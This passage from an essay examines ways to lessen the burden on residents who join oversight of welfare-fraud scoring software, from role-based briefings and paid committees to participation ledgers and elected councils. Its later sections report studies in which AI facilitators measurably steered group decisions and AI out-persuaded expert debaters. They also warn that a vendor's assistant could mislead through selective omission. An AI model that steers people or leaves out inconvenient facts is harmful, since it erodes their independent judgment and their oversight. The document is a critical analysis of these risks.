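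Recruiting through local groups and personal contacts creates a different bias, towards people who are already socially active or connected. The organisers of the Belgian municipal weekend telephoned 115 people at random, and three of them attended. The other 44 participants were volunteers who came through friends, family or advertisements. *A research tool for measuring non-participation of older people* is a small study of older people whom researchers asked to join a digital health project. Of those who declined, 71% rarely took part in social activities, compared with 43% of those who agreed. A benefits office that asks a claimants' association for names will mostly hear from people who already go to meetings, and from whichever side of a disagreement the association favours.

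The prospect of an argument also affects who takes part. People who disliked conflict were less willing to meet their member of Congress, although 60% of them still agreed to. In Glarus, people preferred a lively debate that ended in agreement to either no debate or open dispute. Residents who rarely attended were more likely to choose an assembly only when they expected that kind of agreement. If the town's claimants are known to be divided over the new version, those who most dislike quarrelling with neighbours may stay at home, even if they understand the error rates well.

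## Ways to reduce the burden or move it to others

Most ways to reduce the knowledge burden give residents less to learn, or let them spend less time learning it, but create extra work for officials, experts or a few fellow residents, who usually gain influence as well. For example, if an organiser shortens the briefing pack, somebody has to decide which pages to leave out.

### Giving each group the information it needs

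In *Curated information frameworks and the Governance of artificial intelligence*, LaRosa (2026) objects to releasing everything about a system at once, because people who can't interpret the documents may believe they are informed without understanding the subject any better. LaRosa proposes selecting information for each group according to its role, letting the affected groups help with the selection, and revising it as the system changes.

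LaRosa tried this in 2024 with an apple-picking robot being developed by a laboratory at Oregon State University. In interviews before the workshop, people meant different things by "reliable". An engineer wanted the robot to perform within its tolerances, a grower asked about the return on investment, and farmworkers kept asking "Will it hurt me?" Workshop participants then discussed a scenario in which the robot leaves over half the ripe apples on a tree and moves on without giving a reason, while a human picker follows and collects them. They worked out what each group needed to know about the robot, when, in what form and from whom, and what harm sharing that information might cause. The resulting document specified safety explanations for farmworkers and economic summaries for growers.

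Participants said they felt better able to interpret the robot's behaviour and say when it fell short. LaRosa reports this in general terms, without scores, so it is hard to tell how much anyone learned. LaRosa also recommends updating such a document every three months and bringing people together again each year, but the project's timetable left little time for this.

Whoever selects the information gains power over what others think to ask. Growers judged the robot partly by how much labour it would replace, so a farmworker who received only the safety explanations could miss the figures that mattered most for her job. The benefits office might likewise decide that claimants need a page on appeals but nothing on the threshold for flagging. Even if everything on the page were true, claimants would be less likely to propose a new threshold.

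The office could reduce this risk by letting everyone read every version and by listing what each one leaves out. Claimants could also help choose what to leave out, as LaRosa's framework requires, but those who help must first study the full material, so they carry the burden for the others. LaRosa calls such frameworks "necessary but insufficient" for accountable governance. "Necessary" seems too strong, since Amsterdam's Participation Council found specific faults in Smart Check without such a framework.

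### Studying alone or in a group

Residents can also share the work of learning by discussing the material. In *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*, Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues tested whether discussion adds anything to private study. In 2017, they worked with two United States senators, Mike Crapo of Idaho and Thom Tillis of North Carolina, and recruited the senators' constituents to consider immigration reform. The senators didn't attend, but participants knew the senators would receive a report of the results.

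The researchers randomly assigned people to three conditions, and 402 completed the study. In the first, 198 people joined moderated online text discussions of 45 minutes to an hour, in groups of two to nine. In the second, 102 people worked alone through the same videos, policy options and trade-offs, on screens they couldn't skip quickly. The 102 people in the control group had the same information but could skip it. Everyone then answered 41 questions, including a six-question factual quiz. Most of the studies described earlier had no such quiz.

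| Gain over the control group, in percentage points | Studying alone | Discussing in a group |
|---|---|---|
| All measures together | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| Satisfaction with the session | 4 | 10 |
| Sense of having learned or changed one's mind | 5 | 9 |
| Enthusiasm about the issue | 3 | 9 |
| Correct answers on the quiz | 7 | 4 |

Discussion clearly improved how people felt about the exercise, but the difference in quiz scores could be due to chance. Both gains were small, since seven percentage points on six questions is less than half a question. Private study also took only 10 to 20 minutes, including the survey. People who discussed the subject felt more strongly that they had learned something, without scoring clearly higher, which is a reason for caution about polls that ask participants to rate their own knowledge.

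About 81% of the participants had a university degree, so the study provides little evidence about people who find reading hard. Minozzi and colleagues found no signs that people without degrees benefited less from discussion, but there were too few of them to rule out a moderate difference. Another 32 people took part in a discussion but never completed the survey. The researchers weighted their results to correct for differences between the groups. They concede that the drawbacks of public deliberation may still outweigh its benefits.

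This suggests that the town could let residents learn the basic facts alone, when it suits them, and save the meetings for discussion. It isn't a reason to drop the meetings, because the quiz covered only facts in the materials. No briefing pack contains what a claimant knows about living for three weeks without money. Discussion can bring that out, but the claimant then has to explain her life to the other 24 members.

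### Paying a few people to study

Paying people to learn is an obvious cure for rational ignorance. *Appointed Learning for the Common Good* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada, 2020) extends Martinelli's model by giving the decision to a randomly chosen committee and spreading the cost of the committee's learning over the whole population.

Suppose the town has 30,000 taxpayers and pays each panel member $300 for her 20 hours of study. As a taxpayer, each member contributes one cent to her own payment. If the other 24 members have all studied, a right decision has to be worth about $44 to her before her own study makes sense, compared with $1.3 million without the payment. If she were the only member, her vote would always decide, and a right decision would need to be worth only about three cents to her.

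In the model, small committees generally do better, because each extra member makes the others less likely to cast the deciding vote and so less inclined to study. In Martinelli's example, where γ sets how much less effort it takes to learn a little than a lot, a committee of one is the most likely to be right when γ is 2 or less. Larger committees can do better when γ is above 2 and learning takes a lot of effort.

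All this assumes the town can check how much each member studied. A flat fee for attending, like the one the jurors in Manchester and Coventry received, pays people the same whether or not they read anything. For cases where nobody can check, Gersbach and colleagues propose tying the payment to the margin of the vote. Members who have studied agree more often than members who guess, so a wide margin is a sign of effort. This version needs at least three members, and some of them may have to pay instead of being paid.

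The model also assumes that everyone wants the same result, that members don't talk, and that each votes according to what she found. On a real panel, a payment that rewarded wide margins would give members a reason to vote with the majority. A shift worker who disagreed because the software treats her differently could cost the other members money.

Small committees lose local knowledge too. If the town drew three honest claimants by lot, there would be a 72% chance that none had an irregular income, compared with about 7% if it drew 25. Gersbach and colleagues describe a partial remedy for the loss of rights, but not for the loss of knowledge. The committee votes first, everyone else votes after seeing its result, and the town adds the two counts.

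### Making agencies and developers do more of the work

The office and its vendor already know much of what residents struggle to find out, so it would often take less work for them to explain it than for 25 people to search for it separately. The simplest way to explain it is plain documentation. Birhane and colleagues describe the Data Card Playbook, a set of templates and exercises that helps teams document datasets so that more people can understand them. They point out that participants in such exercises have fixed roles and narrow tasks, and that a developer can use a well-documented dataset in a system that targets refugees. In the town, residents could learn from good documentation what the software predicts and how often it is wrong, but the documentation would not give them a chance to object.

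Pandey and Saxena want agencies to do much more. They recommend that the agency carry the burden of proof, publish dissenting testimony and demands not to deploy, and pay for independent community review. It would also have to pass a yearly compliance review to keep using the system. They base these recommendations partly on Oakland's ordinance. Nobody has tested the measures separately.

The burden of proof matters most when evidence is missing, such as a count of the honest people caseworkers investigated before the software. If residents carry the burden, they have to argue for a change without that number, whereas if the office carries it, the office has to collect the number or explain why it should keep the software anyway. Putting the burden on the office could also lead it to abandon useful software because a proper comparison is expensive.

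If town offices had to answer objections in writing, residents would not need to ask the same question at several meetings. But an office can comply by sending stock replies, and opponents can overwhelm a small office with objections. The town could require each reply to include a fact, a document or a reason, and let residents group similar objections.

An independent reviewer can take on technical work that most residents can't do, such as analysing the office's records. Oakland's volunteer commissioners had no full-time staff for such work. Suppose a statistician charges $750 a day. Ten days would cost $7,500, the same as paying 25 residents $15 an hour for 20 hours of study each. Residents still have to decide whether to trust her, and if they all rely on her report, they will all repeat her mistakes. A reviewer who hopes the office will give her more work also has a reason to go easy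 on it, so the panel should choose her and the town should commit the money before she starts.

### A ledger of contributions

Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, proposes a participation ledger, a shared record that links what people contributed to what developers changed. In one illustration, residents complain that AI-generated images of a public space leave out continuous paths for wheelchairs. The ledger would work like this:

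1. The organiser records the complaint, along with the contributors' consent and terms of pay.
2. The developer records the change it makes in response.
3. The complaint becomes a test, consisting of a set of prompts and rules for scoring the images, which the developer runs again on every later version.
4. If a later version fails, an authorised community representative can use a "capability voucher" to ask for a pause until the developer has fixed the fault.
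5. Contributors earn "participation credits" when their test proves useful again, and the organiser can convert these into payment.

In the town, the shift workers' complaint could become a rule that the software may flag no more than 15% of honest claimants with irregular incomes. The vendor would check this at every update, so the workers wouldn't have to explain the problem to each new manager. The ledger mainly reduces repeated epistemic labour. It does little for a newcomer who has yet to learn what a false flag is. It also creates a lot of record-keeping for the organiser and developer.

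No public agency has used the ledger yet. Mushkani built a data format for it, checked that sample entries fitted the format, and searched the documents of four urban AI projects for the information the ledger requires. Only one project reported its terms of pay, and none fully recorded which contributions led to which changes. This is good evidence that such records are missing, but it doesn't show that keeping them would give participants more influence.

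Mushkani acknowledges that an organisation could use the ledger to track critics, that credits could pressure people into taking part or tempt them to submit poor contributions, and that the paperwork could become a burden. A voucher is enforceable only if the agency's rules or its contract with the vendor provide for it.

More seriously, the ledger could fall into the legibility trap that Pandey and Saxena describe. A demand to stop scoring poor people altogether can't be turned into a test for a later version of the software to pass. Under the ledger, a claimant could therefore earn credits for years by helping the vendor repair the software, but earn nothing for asking the office to abandon it. The town could lessen this bias by paying for all testimony, recording demands to end the scoring as separate entries, and setting a deadline for replying to them.

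### AI that explains and mediates

An AI assistant could reduce the knowledge burden more directly than any of these measures. A resident could paste in a page of the briefing pack at any hour and ask privately, in her own language, what it means. Suppose this cut her study time from 20 hours to five. In a silent vote where nobody else has studied, the gain she needs to justify the effort would fall from $6,200 to about $1,550. But if the office follows the panel's advice only one time in four, the required gain would return to about $6,200, cancelling the benefit.

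Recent trials have mostly tested AI as a helper in group discussions. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three an online hiring task. Each member knew some facts about the three candidates that the whole group knew and some that nobody else did. The group could identify the best candidate only by combining what its members knew. Groups usually do badly at this because they keep discussing what everyone already knows.

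In two-thirds of the groups, an AI facilitator summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when agreement came too quickly. It had no information about which candidate was best. With its help, 56.5% of groups chose correctly, compared with 32.6% without a facilitator. The result was the same whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. When it wrote to the whole group, members shared an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without a facilitator.

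This is encouraging for a panel on which one person knows about error rates and another about the shared letterbox. However, Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously. Part of the improvement may therefore come from greater agreement among people who were already close to the answer. The researchers also did not compare the facilitator with a human one, and their task had one right answer, while a decision about false accusations may not have one.

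AI facilitation had weaker results on a task with no right answer. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) reports two studies in which 879 people, in groups of three, divided real donations among charities. AI facilitation didn't significantly improve consensus, and participation remained just as unequal. The facilitator also measurably steered the groups, yet participants preferred discussions with it. An organiser who relied on a satisfaction survey would therefore judge the facilitator a success and miss the steering.

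Other systems write a statement for the whole group. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes one of them, the Habermas Machine. Each person writes a short opinion with reasons, and the system drafts several statements of what the group has in common. Members vote for the one they prefer and criticise it, the system writes revised versions, and members vote again. According to *Agora* (2026), participants often found the Habermas Machine's statements clearer, more informative and more impartial than those of human mediators.

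*Habermolt* (2026) points out that such systems do little to reduce participants' own work, since people still have to read, write and come back. Most of the work saved is the organiser's. The paper's title names a more radical solution, "Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives". Such a representative would face the same difficulty as a relative who decides for a patient, because it would have to know what the resident wants and what that implies for a question she may never have considered.

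Whoever runs the mediator also gains power over how the group's views are presented. *Agora* mentions concerns about bias, misrepresentation and concentrated power of interpretation. If only two of 25 members have irregular incomes, a statement meant to express common ground could easily leave out the complaint that matters most to them. The panel could guard against this by publishing every member's original opinion next to the statement and allowing written dissents.

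### When the assistant can persuade

Producing relevant information quickly makes an AI assistant useful, but also persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy position, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. AI moved opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than these debaters did.

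The debaters averaged 54 words per reply, and the AI averaged 294. In a second experiment, 43 debaters returned after eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, and the AI still did better by 4.1 points. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, the difference disappeared. The AI's advantage was larger among participants who knew less about the issue, at 7.0 points compared with 5.4. In a final experiment on real donations to charity, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers.

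Unlike these systems, which were instructed to persuade, an assistant for the panel would be instructed to explain, so it might move opinions much less. But the people who most need an explanation also have the least knowledge to check it against, and a long, fluent answer could mislead them by leaving out one inconvenient number, even if every sentence were true. Limiting both the length and the speed of answers removed the AI's advantage over the coached debaters in the experiment. The panel could do the same, but explanations would then take longer.

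If everyone uses the same assistant, their errors are also no longer independent. When 25 residents are each right 80% of the time and make separate mistakes, the majority is almost always right. If they all repeat the answer of one assistant that is right 80% of the time, the majority is right only 80% of the time.

The danger is greatest when the assistant's maker has an interest in the decision. If the town's vendor supplied the assistant, the vendor would gain from answers that gave the 80% of frauds its system catches but left out that only 14% of its flags are correct. The conflict is harder to avoid for panels on AI policy, because the companies that make the most capable assistants are often the ones the panel might want to regulate. An assistant could be biased even if its maker didn't intend it, because the staff who choose its training and instructions may sincerely think their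 own view of regulation is the balanced one.

The town could choose an assistant from a company with no stake in the contract and have the independent reviewer test it on questions with known answers, such as how many of the 1,140 flags are false. Members could also ask a second assistant, from another company, the important questions and keep the answers for the reviewer to check for omissions. Each precaution gives somebody more work, and members would still need to know enough to recognise an important question.

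### Leaving more to elected bodies

Perhaps organisers should ask less of residents. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI, from development to deployment, and thinks it rests on weak grounds. His objection that participation takes time and money is particularly strong here. If studying the software is hardest for the claimants it affects most, excusing them from that work benefits them.

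Birhane and colleagues want more participation, but they also set limits on it. They argue that decision-makers in a democracy are accountable to citizens as holders of rights. Participation is therefore not the best way to settle questions that belong to laws and democratic institutions, and no process that a private company convenes can replace democratic politics. They say that matters such as the coercive enforcement of law need stronger forms of legitimacy. A fraud investigation that can stop a household's income comes close to coercive enforcement.

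An elected town council has advantages over the panel because it can order the office to produce documents and voters can remove its members. Claimants also should not have to understand error rates to be protected from a bad system.

If the council takes over, though, councillors have to learn about the software, and they may rely on briefings from the officials who bought it. Residents still have to judge the councillors, and with one vote among thousands, each has little reason to learn enough to do so. This is the problem Downs described, now with more voters. An elected body can also understand an objection and still outvote the people who raised it, as Detroit's council apparently did over facial recognition.

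Advocates of participation reply that elected bodies lack the knowledge that affected people have. *To democratize or not to democratize AI?* defends community-based approaches by arguing that local knowledge and control make AI more effective and less harmful. It adds that organisers must choose carefully who participates and in which decisions, which brings its position closer to that of the critics.

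In *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism*, Gautam (2024) proposes that participants consider whether to use AI at all and what could replace it. Gautam cites a review by Delgado and colleagues, who found that only 10 of 80 participatory projects involved people in setting the AI system's scope and purpose, and only three involved them throughout. Most of the disappointing results therefore come from projects that gave participants little power, so they are weak evidence of what people could do with more. But under Gautam's proposal, participants would also have more to learn, since they would need to know how well the alternatives to AI work.

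The case for elected bodies is strongest on who should decide, but those bodies still need information from the people affected, and participation is best justified as a way to provide it. The town could let its council decide and pay 25 claimants to spend an hour each describing what happened after the software flagged them. That would take 25 hours of residents' time instead of the 500 that the panel would spend studying. Because the interviewers would control the questions, the council should require them to ask whether the office ought to score claims at all, and to publish the answers. Claimants who wanted to study the software could still join a panel, but the others could be heard without first becoming experts.

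| Remedy | What it reduces | Who carries the work afterwards | Evidence | New distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information selected by role | Time spent finding relevant facts | Whoever selects and updates the material | One workshop on an apple-picking robot, without reported scores | People may not think of options outside their own version |
| Group discussion | Difficulty of learning from other members' experience | Members who explain their lives to the rest | An experiment with 402 people, with greater satisfaction but no clear extra gain in facts | People may feel better informed than they are |
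| Small paid committees | The personal cost of studying | Taxpayers, and the few members who study | Mathematical models that assume shared interests | Missing local knowledge, and pressure to agree if pay depends on votes |
| Documentation and a duty to answer | Searching for facts and repeating objections | Agencies and developers | Recommendations drawn partly from Oakland, not tested separately | Stock replies, or floods of objections |
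| Funded independent review | Technical analysis | The reviewer, and whoever pays | No direct test | Everyone shares the reviewer's errors |
| Participation ledger | Explaining the same problem again | Organisers and developers who keep the records | A design and four document-based cases, with no deployment | Rewards for repairing a system but not for opposing it |
| AI assistants and mediators | Time spent reading, and the organiser's work of summarising | The system's operator, and people who check it | Better decisions in a task with one right answer, but no clear gain in consensus on charity donations | Steering, shared errors and the maker's own interests |
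| Decisions by elected bodies | Most of the technical study by residents | Councillors and their advisers | Arguments about legitimacy, not a comparison of results | Dependence on official briefings, and minorities who lose the vote |
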